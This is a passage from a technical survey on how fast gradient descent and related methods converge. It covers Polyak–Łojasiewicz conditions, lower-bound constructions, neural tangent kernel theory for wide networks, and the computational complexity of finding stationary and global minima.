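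The hard function has many coordinates, with terms that link each one to the next in a chain. Each coordinate also has a parabola with its minimum at zero, modified to be flat exactly where the coordinate starts. At the start, only the first coordinate has a slope. When it moves, the link creates a slope on the second, and so on down the chain, so each new gradient lets at most one more coordinate move. The number of coordinates is proportional to κ log(1/ε), and the height cannot fall to a fraction ε of its starting value until about half of them have moved. The argument needs a space with at least as many dimensions as there are coordinates.

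The flat spots lie away from the minimum, and momentum can still help close to it. Feng and Yuan (2026) proved in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* that Nesterov's method accelerates near the solutions of a PL function whose second derivatives are continuous.

Noisy gradients widen the difference in step counts between strongly convex and PL functions. If each gradient estimate has variance at most σ², the noise makes strongly convex problems take on the order of σ²/(με) steps to reach height ε. Masiha, Kiyavash and Thiran (2026) proved in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* that PL functions need κ times as many steps in the worst case, and that no method can avoid the extra factor.

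### Flatter minima

The function x⁴ has a single minimum and no other stationary point, but it does not satisfy the PL condition. Half its squared slope is 8x² times its height, and 8x² shrinks to zero at the minimum, so no positive μ satisfies the condition. A step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 4ηx², which approaches 1 as x shrinks. Once x is small, each step raises 1/x² by about 8η, so the height after t steps is about 1/(8ηt)², and reaching height ε takes about 1/(8η√ε) steps.

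The curvature of x⁴ is at most 12 between −1 and 1, which suggests a step size of η = 1/12. From x = 1, gradient descent then needs roughly 150 steps to reach a height of 10⁻⁴ and about 15,000 to reach 10⁻⁸. Each further 100-fold drop in height takes about ten times as many steps as the last, whereas under PL it would take the same number.

A weaker version of the PL condition covers flat minima such as that of x⁴. Near a minimum where the height grows like the distance to the power p, with p > 2, the height is at most a constant times the slope to the power p/(p − 1), which is 4/3 for x⁴. The standard analysis of gradient descent then gives a step count of order 1/ε^((p−2)/p) to get within ε of the minimum height.

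| Height near the minimum | Order of the step count | For ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1/ε^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| x⁶ | 1/ε^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| x¹⁰ | 1/ε^(4/5) | 63,000 |
| limit of large p | 1/ε | 1,000,000 |

In June 2026, Masiha and colleagues proved that these exponents are the best possible. For each power, every deterministic method that uses only gradients needs that many steps, up to a constant factor, on some function satisfying the weaker condition. Other functions in the same class can be easier. For example, smooth convex functions on a bounded region all satisfy the condition in the limit of large p, but momentum minimises them in about 1/√ε steps instead of 1/ε.

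Their theorem assumes the weaker condition only at points no higher than the start, because only constant functions can satisfy it on the whole space when L is finite. A finite L means the squared slope is at most 2L times the height. If the height is also at most a constant times the slope to a power below 2, then the height is bounded. But along a path of steepest ascent from any point above the minimum, the slope never falls below some fixed positive number, so the height eventually exceeds any bound. The function x⁴ can satisfy the weaker condition everywhere because its curvature grows without limit, so it has no finite L.

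### Criticisms of the condition

The retrospective, from November 2026, collects ten years of objections. In 2015, Francis Bach pointed out that the constant μ can be so small that the PL rate is worse than the ordinary rate for convex functions for any reasonable number of steps. Karimi and colleagues accept this and give least squares as an example.

The backward heat equation from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the unknown pattern consists of waves 1 to 10, each of height 1, and gradient descent starts from zero. With κ at about 485 million, the PL rate guarantees a 100-fold drop in the loss within 2.2 billion steps, while the convex bound of ½LD²/t guarantees it within about 700 steps.

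Another objection is that PL is hard to verify. A positive lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues establishes strong convexity, and a strongly convex function stays strongly convex when a convex function is added to it. The sum of two PL functions, however, need not be PL. For example, x² + 3 sin²x is PL, but adding a copy of it shifted by π gives a function with a local maximum at π/2 and a minimum on either side. Karimi and colleagues know of no simple general test for PL.

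There are tests for PL in special cases. Suppose the loss is ½‖F(x) − b‖², where F maps the parameters to k predictions. If the k-th singular value of F's matrix of first derivatives never falls below some σ > 0, then the loss is PL with μ = σ². Some results on very wide neural networks rely on versions of this test that hold only in a region. For functions with continuous second derivatives, *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) showed that PL holds close to a local minimum exactly when the minima there form a smooth surface and the curvature is positive in every direction perpendicular to it.

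A third complaint is that PL functions are basically strongly convex. Karimi and colleagues reply that this is true in one sense, since a PL function's value behaves like that of a strongly convex function along the path of steepest descent. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 explain how non-convex PL functions can still be.

Ben Nejma proved that if a PL function has continuous second derivatives and its minima lie in a bounded region, then it has exactly one minimum and is strongly convex near that minimum. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal published the same result earlier in a blog post. In the proof, every point flows downhill to a minimum. This shrinks the space continuously onto the set of minima, so the set cannot have holes. Because the second derivatives are continuous, the set is also a smooth surface without edges, and the only bounded surface with neither edges nor holes is a single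 point.

The theorem does not cover less smooth functions. The squared distance to any closed set is PL (Garrigos, 2023, *Square distance functions are Polyak-Łojasiewicz*). If the set is a circle, the minima form a loop, but the function has a kink at the centre, where every point of the circle is equally near.

Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, proved that every PL function on ordinary space with derivatives of every order equals f* + ‖φ(x)‖², where φ is a smooth map whose derivative has full rank everywhere. If the set of minima is a smoothly bent copy of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, a smooth change of coordinates turns the function into a convex quadratic. Exceptions arise only when the set of minima has at least three dimensions. One such set is the Whitehead manifold, a space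 without holes that cannot be deformed into ordinary three-dimensional space.

*Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Sontag, 2026) extends the theorem to a weaker condition that covers a standard form of logistic regression. In that form, the loss can grow without limit while the slope stays bounded, so no single μ works everywhere.

None of these theorems implies that gradient descent takes the same number of steps on a PL function as on a bowl. Ben Nejma notes that "essentially" in the paper's title refers to topology, not optimization. A change of coordinates can change the step count, as it can for a bowl. If z is the square root of x² + 3 sin²x, with the sign of x, then the function x² + 3 sin²x becomes z². Gradient descent on z reaches the minimum in one step, whereas on x it took eight steps to come within 0.017 of it.

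## Very wide neural networks

Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and gradient descent can usually train them to zero error although their loss is not convex. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) cite experiments in which this worked even with random labels, in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Gradient descent provably reaches zero error if the network is wide enough, meaning that each layer has enough neurons. The weights of such a network barely move during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the loss along the path almost like a convex quadratic function.

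Suppose there are n training examples. Let F(w) be the list of the network's n predictions when its weights are w, y the list of targets, and r = F(w) − y the list of errors. The loss is ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the predictions, with one row per example and one column per weight. The gradient is then Jᵀr, and a step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. If the network were exactly linear in its weights, this would change the predictions by −ηJJᵀr. Writing K for JJᵀ, the errors would follow

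r ← (I − ηK)r.

The n × n matrix K is the *tangent kernel* matrix. Its entry for two examples measures how much a step that corrects the prediction on one also changes the prediction on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and showed that in infinitely wide networks K stays fixed for any finite training time.

As on the quadratic bowl, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. So shrinking every error to a fraction ε of its initial size again takes about κ ln(1/ε) steps, where κ is the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If there are more examples than weights, K has a zero eigenvalue, and gradient descent on the linearized network can't reduce the error along the corresponding eigenvector.

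### Why width makes a network nearly linear

The two-parameter network ab from the first section becomes a wide network if we place m copies of it side by side:

f = (a₁b₁ + … + a_m b_m)/√m.

Suppose half of the pairs start at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), so that the initial output is 0, and gradient descent takes very small steps until the output is 1. With only one training example, K is a single number, the sum of the squares of all the weights divided by m, and it starts at 2.

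| Width m | Final value of the weights in the (1, 1) pairs | Distance moved by all weights together | Final K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.005 | 0.71 | 2.0001 |

The weights move about the same total distance at every width, but in a wide network that distance is spread over more weights. Since no weight changes much, K hardly changes either.

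Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, use a general version of this fact. If the output layer is linear, the second derivatives of the network's output within a fixed distance of a random start shrink roughly as 1/√m.

The loss is still not convex, even close to a minimum. On the curve ab = 1, the midpoint between any two nearby minima lies off the curve, where the loss is positive. Liu and colleagues show that this generally happens when there are more weights than examples, because the minima then form a curved surface.

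### PL* and the convergence theorems

For the squared loss, half the squared slope is ½rᵀKr, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of K times the loss. So wherever that eigenvalue is at least μ,

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ f(w).

Liu and colleagues call this the PL* condition. Unlike the PL condition, it measures the loss from zero rather than from its lowest value, and it only has to hold in a region. They prove that if the condition holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains a solution with zero loss and gradient descent converges to it linearly. The required radius is proportional to ‖r₀‖/μ, where r₀ is the error at the start.

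It remains to show that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above half its initial size throughout this ball, or at least along the path. Du and colleagues prove that while the eigenvalue stays above this level, the error shrinks exponentially, so each neuron can travel only a limited distance, proportional to 1/√m. If m is large enough, that distance is too short for the eigenvalue to fall by half, so the condition never fails.

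The theorem covers two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It assumes that no two training inputs are parallel, which ensures that λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of K at infinite width, is positive.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks, assuming that any two inputs are at least δ apart. They proved that the squared slope is at least a fixed multiple of the loss near the starting point, so this region has no saddles.

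The table gives the orders of the widths and step counts, omitting constants and logarithms of the width. Here p is the probability that the random start is bad, and D is the number of hidden layers.

| Theorem | Network | Width needed | Steps to reach loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | n⁶/(λ₀⁴p³) | (n²/λ₀²) log(1/ε) |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep, ReLU | polynomial in n, D and 1/δ | polynomial in n and D, times (1/δ²) log(1/ε) |
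| Liu and colleagues | deep, smooth neurons, linear output | n/(μ^(6D+2)(λ₀ − μ)²) | (1/(ημ)) log(1/ε) |

With 1,000 examples, the factor n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ neurons. The bound from Liu and colleagues grows only linearly with n, but with three hidden layers and μ = 0.1, its factor 1/μ^(6D+2) is 10²⁰. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply directly to practical networks. They attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in ReLU. But their step count grows only polynomially with depth, whereas previous bounds for ordinary deep networks grew exponentially.

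### Fine detail comes last

The smallest eigenvalue sets the step count for the slowest error, but other errors can disappear much sooner. For the two-layer ReLU network at infinite width, the entry of K for two inputs of length 1 at angle θ is

cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

The second factor is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. If many inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, K depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenvectors are waves around the circle, as in the backward heat equation. A wave with an even number k of crests has an eigenvalue proportional to 1/(k + 1)² + 1/(k − 1)². The wave with one crest has the largest eigenvalue, and the step size below is 1 divided by that eigenvalue.

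| Wave k | Eigenvalue as a share of the largest | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.0084 | 275 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | about 1,130 |

Gradient descent fits the broad shape of the target within a few steps but takes hundreds or thousands to fit fine ripples. This is called *spectral bias*. It is much milder here than in the heat problem because the eigenvalue for wave k falls roughly as 1/k² instead of exponentially. Fitting wave 20 takes only about four times as many steps as fitting wave 10.

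The table omits odd waves with three or more crests. Their eigenvalues are zero because this network has no bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input) and cannot produce them. Allen-Zhu and colleagues append the same constant to every input, which acts as a bias. Different inputs are then never parallel, so by the theorem of Du and colleagues every eigenvalue is positive for any finite set of inputs.

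### Where the linear picture fails

Karimi and colleagues point out that the PL condition can't hold over the whole loss surface of a standard network, because the surface has stationary points that are not minima, such as the saddle of ½(ab − 1)² at the origin. The theorems avoid such points by covering only a region near a random starting point.

In real training, the weights often move farther than the theorems allow. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a 19-layer image classifier with stochastic gradient descent and examined the loss surface around its path. The slope stayed large enough for training to keep lowering the loss, even after the weights had left the region the proof covers. This supports the theorem's conclusion but not its explanation, which relies on the weights staying in that region.

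A more basic objection is that a linearized network can't learn new features. Its predictions are weighted sums of the columns of J, which are fixed at the random start, and training changes only the weights in the sum. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists this "lazy training" as an assumption, along with infinite width and infinitesimal steps. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a follow-up paper proving that a three-layer residual network, in which some connections skip layers, can learn some functions better than any kernel method can.

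Whether training is lazy depends on how the output is scaled as well as on the width. If we divide the sum in the widened example by m instead of √m, the weights in the (1, 1) pairs grow from 1 to 1.55 and K rises by 41 percent at every width. The total distance the weights move then grows with √m, and the linear approximation does not improve as the network gets wider.

### Extra neurons can slow gradient descent

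In the theorems above, extra neurons make fast convergence possible. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) describes a problem in which extra neurons slow convergence instead. The target is the output of one ReLU neuron, max(0, v·x), where the inputs x follow a Gaussian distribution. The trained network is a sum of ReLU neurons with weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on. The loss is averaged over the whole distribution, which amounts to having infinitely many examples, so no finite network is wide enough for the theorems above to apply.

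Earlier work proved that with one trained neuron, the loss falls exponentially with the number of steps T. Xu and Du proved that with two or more trained neurons, it falls as 1/T³, up to constant factors.

Two neurons that are mirror images of each other about v show why. Each has a part along v and a sideways part. The parts along v quickly add up to v, and the sideways parts cancel because they point in opposite directions. The network is then exactly right except on inputs that activate only one of the neurons. If each neuron makes a small angle θ with v, these inputs are a fraction of the distribution proportional to θ, and the error on them is also proportional to θ. The loss, which is the average squared error, is therefore proportional to θ³.

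The slope that pushes the neurons together is therefore proportional to θ², and it fades faster than the angle itself. Near the minimum, a step changes the angle by

θ ← θ(1 − ηθ/π),

so 1/θ grows by about η/π per step. After many steps θ is about π/(ηT), and the loss is proportional to 1/T³. A single trained neuron has no partner to cancel its sideways part, so any deviation affects nearly all inputs on which it is active. Its loss near the minimum is a round bowl with curvature ½.

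With η = ½, the single neuron takes about 12 steps to reduce the loss a thousandfold once it is near the minimum. The mirrored pair, starting at θ = 0.2, takes about 280 steps for the first thousandfold reduction and about 2,800 for the next. The pair's minima are flat, like those in the previous section, and the loss rises as the cube of the distance from them.

The slowdown does not occur if all the neurons start parallel to v or all start equal. In these cases the loss falls exponentially, but a random start has zero probability of meeting either condition.

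The theorem requires starting weights of size at most order s^(−4226) for s neurons, which is about 10^(−1272) for two. Its lower bound also applies only to gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. However, Xu and Du saw the same slowdown in experiments with ordinary steps and starting weights of size about 0.1, so the slowdown does not seem to require such small weights.

### Local PL regions

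Gradient descent still converges fast when K changes during training, as long as K's smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. Liu and colleagues used this to analyze wide networks that apply a nonlinear function to their output. K can change considerably in these networks, but PL* still holds near the starting point if the slope of the output function never gets close to zero.

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, apply the idea to networks of moderate width. Suppose K has smallest eigenvalue λ₀ at the start and changes by at most C per unit of distance. Then the loss satisfies a PL inequality with μ = λ₀ − CR within distance R of the start, provided μ is positive. Assuming that gradient descent stays in this region, the theorem shows that it converges linearly with a small enough fixed step size. The theorem covers only the squared loss.

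They tested this on a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on 11,982 images to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. The gap between the current loss and the final loss shrank by about 1.5 percent per step between steps 20 and 200. At that rate, a 100-fold drop takes about 310 steps. Measuring the gap from the final loss rather than from the unknown minimum makes convergence look somewhat faster than it is.

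The smallest eigenvalue of K stayed positive, falling from 0.079 to 0.062, but they computed it on only 100 images. Their K is divided by the number of images, and adding images can't raise the smallest eigenvalue of the undivided matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of K on the full set is therefore at most about 0.0005. With their step size of 0.001, the theorem could not guarantee a 100-fold drop in fewer than about nine million steps. The PL inequality may well hold along the path, but the smallest eigenvalue does not explain the speed. A more likely explanation is spectral bias, with most of the initial error lying along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

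At width 1,024, the same step size moved the weights 1.87 from their starting point, which took them out of the region. Halving the step size reduced that distance to 0.16 and restored steady convergence. In these networks, the smallest eigenvalue of K roughly doubled with each doubling of width up to 512, so a step size that works for a narrow network can be too large for a wide one.

Other work from 2025 relies less on the weights staying near their starting values but has other restrictions. According to Aich and colleagues, Xu and co-authors proved local PL inequalities for two-layer networks under looser conditions on width, step size and starting weights, but only for linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between layers. An and Lu proved that stochastic gradient descent converges with positive probability, but they assume a local PL-type inequality and a further condition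 on the shape of the loss.

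## Any smooth surface at all: what the general theorem promises

The convergence rates for bowls, PL functions and very wide networks all rely on a lower bound for the slope at a given height. Many losses have no such bound, but the first section's result can still apply to them. It assumes only that the loss is smooth with constant L and starts a finite height Δ above its lowest value. Gradient descent then finds a gradient of length ε or less in at most 2LΔ/ε² steps. With L = Δ = 1, that is at most 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01 and 2 million for ε = 0.001.

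Adding up the descent inequality over the first T steps gives slightly more. If g_k is the gradient at step k, then

‖g₀‖² + ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_(T−1)‖² ≤ 2LΔ.

The guarantee applies to the smallest gradient so far, which need not be the latest. The gradient can shrink as the path passes a saddle and then grow again. But the sum also implies that at most 2LΔ/ε² steps in the whole run can have a gradient longer than ε.

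Choosing the step length more carefully does not improve the bound. An exact line search moves along the downhill direction until the loss stops falling. *On the complexity of the steepest-descent with exact linesearches* (Cartis, Gould and Toint, 2012) shows that this step is at least 1/L times the length of the gradient, so it lowers the loss at least as much as the fixed step does, and the same sum applies.

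### A slope that fades slowly

Gradient descent can be about this slow. Cartis and colleagues describe a one-parameter surface, from their earlier work, on which the slope shrinks almost as slowly as the theorem allows. The surface slopes downhill forever but gets flatter along the way. With step size 1, the k-th step has length 1/k^a, where a is slightly above ½, and lowers the loss by the square of that length.

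For a = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526, the first three steps have lengths 1, 0.69 and 0.56. The squares of the step lengths add up to about 19.6 over infinitely many steps, so the starting height is finite. The slope first reaches 0.01 after about 6,300 steps and 0.001 after about 500,000. Each further tenfold reduction in slope takes about 79 times as many steps, compared with 100 times in the theorem.

Values of a closer to ½ bring this factor closer to 100 but require a greater starting height. At a = ½ the falls would be 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which add up to infinity. A single surface can therefore come as close as we like to the exponent 2 but cannot match 1/ε² for every ε.

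This example would not slow an exact line search, which would run downhill without stopping. Cartis and colleagues therefore added a second parameter, which confines the path to a narrowing corridor. Each step ends at the opposite side of the corridor, at a right angle to the last. The path zigzags and needs about 1/ε^(2a′) steps, where 2a′ can again be any number below 2.

### One new coordinate per gradient

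These examples slow down gradient descent but leave open whether another method could do better. The lower bound of Carmon and colleagues, which the first section quoted, covers all black-box methods. Its hard function is a chain of T coordinates, much like the chain in the lower bound for PL functions. For positive coordinates its terms are

−Ψ(1)Φ(x₁) − Ψ(x₁)Φ(x₂) − … − Ψ(x_(T−1))Φ(x_T),

and mirror-image terms cover the negative ones. The function Φ rises smoothly from 0 to a ceiling, so the loss falls as x₂ grows, provided that the factor Ψ(x₁) in front is positive. But Ψ is exactly zero up to ½ and positive only beyond it.

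At the origin, the slope is nonzero only in x₁. The slope in x₂ appears once x₁ exceeds ½, the slope in x₃ once x₂ exceeds ½, and so on. Each gradient is nonzero in at most one new coordinate, so a method that moves only along coordinates where an earlier gradient was nonzero needs at least T steps to move x_T away from zero. The gradient's norm stays above 1 as long as at least one coordinate is smaller than 1 in size, so the method also needs at least T steps to find a small gradient.

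Scaling turns this into a bound. The chain's height above its minimum is at most 12T, and its smoothness constant is some number ℓ that does not depend on T. Stretching all lengths by s and multiplying all heights by Ls²/ℓ gives a function with smoothness constant L whose gradient stays longer than Ls/ℓ. For s = ℓε/L, that length is ε and the height is at most 12Tℓε²/L. A starting height of Δ therefore has room for a chain of

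T = LΔ/(12ℓε²)

coordinates. Gradient descent is sure to gain ε²/(2L) per step, and the chain allows a method to gain no more than a constant times that for each coordinate.

A method might also move along x_T by guessing, before finding any slope there. Carmon and colleagues prevent this by rotating the chain inside a larger space, so that its axes point in unknown directions. They need only 2T + 1 dimensions to keep every hidden axis perpendicular to all the points a deterministic method has tried so far. For randomised methods, they choose the rotation at random in about T² log T dimensions. A random guess then has only a tiny component along any hidden axis, and Ψ is flat for tiny values. The function is exactly constant in the hidden directions, so its higher derivatives do not reveal them either.

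*The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) shows that querying many points at once does not help in high dimensions. If the dimension is at least about 1/ε⁴, methods still need on the order of 1/ε² rounds, even if the number of points they query per round grows as any polynomial in the dimension.

With few parameters, other methods can be much faster than gradient descent. Suppose there is one parameter and the loss slopes downward at the start. The loss cannot fall by more than Δ over a distance Δ/ε, so the slope must be no steeper than ε somewhere in that interval. Comparing the loss at the ends of each half shows which half must contain such a point, and repeated halving finds it. For L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.001, this takes about 20 halvings, compared with the theorem's 2 million steps.

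This search needs the values of the loss. *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions* (2022) shows that gradient descent is optimal among deterministic methods that use only gradients, for any number of parameters, even one. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) gives a method for two parameters that uses only loss values and needs on the order of 1/ε of them.

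### Smoother surfaces

Improving on 1/ε² in high dimension requires an extra assumption, commonly that the Hessian also changes at a limited rate. Momentum then helps, even though the method still uses only values and gradients. One such method, "convex until proven guilty", runs accelerated gradient descent as though the surface were convex. If progress is slower than convexity would guarantee, the points visited so far include a pair between which the surface bends downward, and the method uses the direction between them to lower the loss.

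The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent is the power of 1/ε in the number of gradients, and the last column gives 1/ε raised to that power for ε = 0.001.

| What the method can rely on | Exponent of the best method | Best lower bound before 2026 | Lower bound now | Count for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Smooth gradient and Hessian | 7/4 | 12/7 | 7/4 | 180,000 |
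| Smooth third derivatives as well | 5/3 | 8/5 | 5/3 | 100,000 |
| Smooth Hessian, which the method can see | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 32,000 |
| Smooth gradient and a convex surface | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Smooth gradient, noisy estimates | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Noisy estimates that vary smoothly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1,000,000,000 |

Carmon, Duchi and colleagues proved the older bounds of 12/7 and 8/5 in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017). The remaining gaps were small, a factor of 1.3 for the Hessian case at ε = 0.001, but they stayed open for nine years until Zhou closed both in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026). Zhou had made little progress on the problem in 2019 and returned to it in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found the construction. The construction replaces each link of the chain with a block of coordinates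 that the signal must cross one at a time. The theorem also shows that smoothness beyond the third derivative cannot improve the exponent further.

Zhou's bound covers deterministic methods. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the exponent 7/4 to randomised methods. An AI system did almost all of the work. The proof also shows where 7/4 comes from. The hard surface is a sequence of about 1/ε^(3/2) quadratic bowls, and a method must nearly minimise each one before the slope of the next appears. With the smoothness constants set to 1, each bowl has a condition number κ of about 1/√ε.

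Momentum needs about √κ = 1/ε^(1/4) steps per bowl, and multiplying by the number of bowls gives a total of 1/ε^(7/4). For ε = 0.001, that is 32,000 bowls at about 5.6 steps each. Plain gradient descent needs about κ steps per bowl, which brings the total back to 1/ε². So in this construction, the total comes partly from ill-conditioning and partly from the number of bowls in the sequence.

### Noisy gradients

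With its constants, the first section's count of about 1/ε⁴ for stochastic gradient descent is on the order of LΔσ²/ε⁴ gradient estimates when ε is below σ. This assumes that each estimate is right on average and that its squared error averages at most σ². Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that no method can improve on this count by more than a constant factor under these assumptions.

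They use the same chain but put all the noise on the coordinate that the next gradient would reveal. If the true slope there is about ε, the estimate is zero most of the time and ε/p with a small probability p. The average is still ε, and the squared error averages about ε²/p, so p can be as small as about ε²/σ² without exceeding the limit σ². For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, only about one estimate in 10,000 reveals the next coordinate, so the whole chain takes about 10,000 times as long.

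Averaging gives the same order. The mean of σ²/ε² estimates has a typical error of about ε, which is good enough for one ordinary step, and there are about LΔ/ε² steps. On a convex surface, the two counts add instead of multiplying. With L = Δ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the total is on the order of 10,000 estimates with convexity and 100 million without it.

The exponent falls to 3 under the additional assumption that gradient estimates from one batch of data differ little, on average, between two nearby points. The method must also be able to evaluate both points on the same batch. The noise then largely cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so a method can update an accurate old gradient with a few samples instead of estimating a new one from scratch. Arjevani and colleagues proved that the best possible exponent is 3 under this assumption and 4 without it.

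### A small gradient at a great height

The loss can still be high where the gradient is small. On the slowly flattening surface of Cartis and colleagues, with a starting height of 19.6, the slope falls to 0.01 after 6,300 steps, when the loss is about 12 above its lowest value. After 500,000 steps the slope is 0.001 and the loss is about 9.5 above its lowest value.

This is also why the theorem is compatible with surfaces that have only one stationary point but on which gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to reach a low loss, such as the curved valley in the next section. The gradient there becomes small long before the loss is low.

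### The cost of each further digit

The step count 2LΔ/ε² is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of correct digits. Each further digit of accuracy in the gradient multiplies it by 100. With L = Δ = 1, ten digits take 2 × 10²⁰ steps. On a PL function with κ = 100, each further digit takes about 460 more steps.

Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, give strong reasons to think that no algorithm avoids this exponential growth on all smooth surfaces, even when there are only two parameters. Their theorem concerns the following problem.

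The task is to find any point where gradient descent stops, meaning that the next step lowers the loss by at most ε, or moves by at most ε. The input is a function, its gradient, a step size, the accuracy ε and a smoothness constant. The algorithm may read the formulas for the function and gradient, which are made of additions, multiplications, maxima, minima and comparisons. The parameters must stay in a bounded region with flat sides, such as the unit square. If a step would leave the region, gradient descent moves to the nearest point inside.

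Finding an approximate Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point is an equivalent task. At a KKT point, the gradient is zero or the boundary blocks all descent.

Fearnley and colleagues proved that these tasks are complete for the class PPAD ∩ PLS, even on the unit square. The tasks belong to the class, and an efficient algorithm for any of them would solve every problem in the class efficiently. PPAD contains problems that reduce to finding another end of a line in an enormous network, given one end. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is one example. PLS contains problems that reduce to finding a state that a given rule for local improvement can no longer improve. In both classes, a solution always exists and is easy to check, but there may be exponentially many places to look.

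In their proof, Fearnley and colleagues draw the network of lines on the square as paths on an exponentially fine grid and shape the surface around them. Gradient descent can stop only at the ends of lines or where a falling path meets a rising one. At each of these meetings, they insert a labyrinth that encodes a PLS problem, so finding the stopping point there requires solving that problem.

The theorem also showed that CLS, a class that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had introduced in 2011 for local search over continuous spaces, equals PPAD ∩ PLS. They had conjectured that it was smaller.

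The evidence that the gradient problem is hard is conditional. An efficient algorithm for it would let us take any PPAD problem and any PLS problem and efficiently solve at least one of the two. Researchers have spent decades without finding an efficient algorithm for the hardest problems in either class, and a standard assumption in cryptography also implies that CLS is hard. But if P = NP, all these problems are easy. The gradient problem is probably not NP-hard, since that would imply NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

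The problem is hard only when ε is exponentially small compared with the length of the input. If 1/ε and the other constants are at most polynomial in that length, gradient descent solves the problem in polynomial time in any dimension. Even when ε is exponentially small, the problem is tractable for functions of one parameter and for convex functions. Without a boundary, the problem is at least as hard, because Hollender and Zampetakis proved that finding approximate stationary points over the whole space is PLS-complete.

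Hard instances can have simple formulas. *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023) proves that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete for quadratic polynomials in many parameters on a box. *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* (2026) proves that this holds even when the coefficients are small. However, small coefficients make the problem easy for bilinear polynomials, which have no squared terms.

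### A dimple in one of 10ᵈ cells

Finding the lowest point is harder still. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) presents a classical argument that uses a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, divided into 10ᵈ cells, ten along each side. The surface is flat at height zero except in one cell, where it forms an upside-down pyramid of depth 0.05 and slope 1.

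Every query outside that cell returns a height of zero and a slope of zero. We can build a bad surface for any given deterministic method by running the method on a completely flat surface and putting the dimple in the last cell it visits. The method then needs at least 10ᵈ queries to find a point below zero. If the dimple's position is random, the average is still about half that. At a trillion queries per second, visiting every cell takes about three years for d = 20 and 32 billion years for d = 30.

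No method can do much better than checking the centre of every cell, which finds the minimum in 10ᵈ queries. Gradient descent does not move if it starts outside the dimple, because the gradient there is exactly zero. It therefore meets the general theorem's goal before taking a step.

The pyramid has kinks, but the bound from Ma and colleagues in the first section shows that the minimum of a smooth surface can be hard to find in the same way.

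In *First Order Methods take Exponential Time to Converge to Global Minimizers*, Kesari and Honorio (2021) derive a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension d when gradients are noisy, using a surface with 2ᵈ wells of random depth. They argue that a method must identify all the wells because any unexamined one might be the deepest.

All these arguments treat the surface as a black box, but knowing its formula does not remove the difficulty. Danilova and colleagues describe a polynomial of degree four that encodes a puzzle about a list of whole numbers a₁, …, a_n. The question is whether one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each number so that the total is zero. For 3, 1 and 2 one can, since 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The polynomial is

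(x₁⁴ + … + x_n⁴) − (x₁² + … + x_n²)²/n + (a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n)⁴ + (1 − x₁)⁴.

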